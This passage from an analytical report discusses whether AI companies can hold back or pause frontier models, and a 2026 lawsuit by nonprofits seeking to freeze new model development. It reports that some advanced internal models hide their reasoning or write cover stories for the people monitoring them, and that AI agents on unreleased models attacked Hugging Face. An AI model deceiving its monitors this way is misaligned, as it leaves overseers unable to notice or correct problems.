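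A company that holds back a model gives up revenue, so this is some evidence that the companies can still restrain themselves, but much weaker evidence that they will keep doing so. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

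Holding back a model also does more to delay the economic point of no return than the technical one. Hospitals and banks can't come to depend on a model they have never used, but the model can still cause harm from inside the company that built it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

According to Mills's sources, some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, a company could become unable to notice a problem in a model it has never sold. Companies also have good reasons to keep using such models. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

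Pausing training goes further than withholding a finished model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve its security. Neither company needed a rival's agreement to do this, but a short pause sets a company back far less than a lasting halt would.

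### The lawsuit against five AI companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The groups also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the complaint treats developing superintelligence and self-improving AI as unlawful practices.

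The groups warn that the companies' plans could lead to a permanent loss of control, so they evidently think there is still time to prevent one. In their lawsuit, they have to pay their lawyers to seek a halt, but the companies, their investors and their customers would bear most of the cost of stopping. A small organisation can therefore seek a halt that it could never afford to pay for itself.

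However, this attempt may not have a real chance of success. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the next day, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response. For the case to succeed, the judge would have to accept that a law on unfair business practices can justify halting a whole line of research, and the companies could appeal.

If the groups lose, they could turn to Congress, where Democrats calling for AI regulation had just won control. If they win, the order would apply to the companies they sued, but it would not stop a developer in China or anyone who has already downloaded a model's weights.
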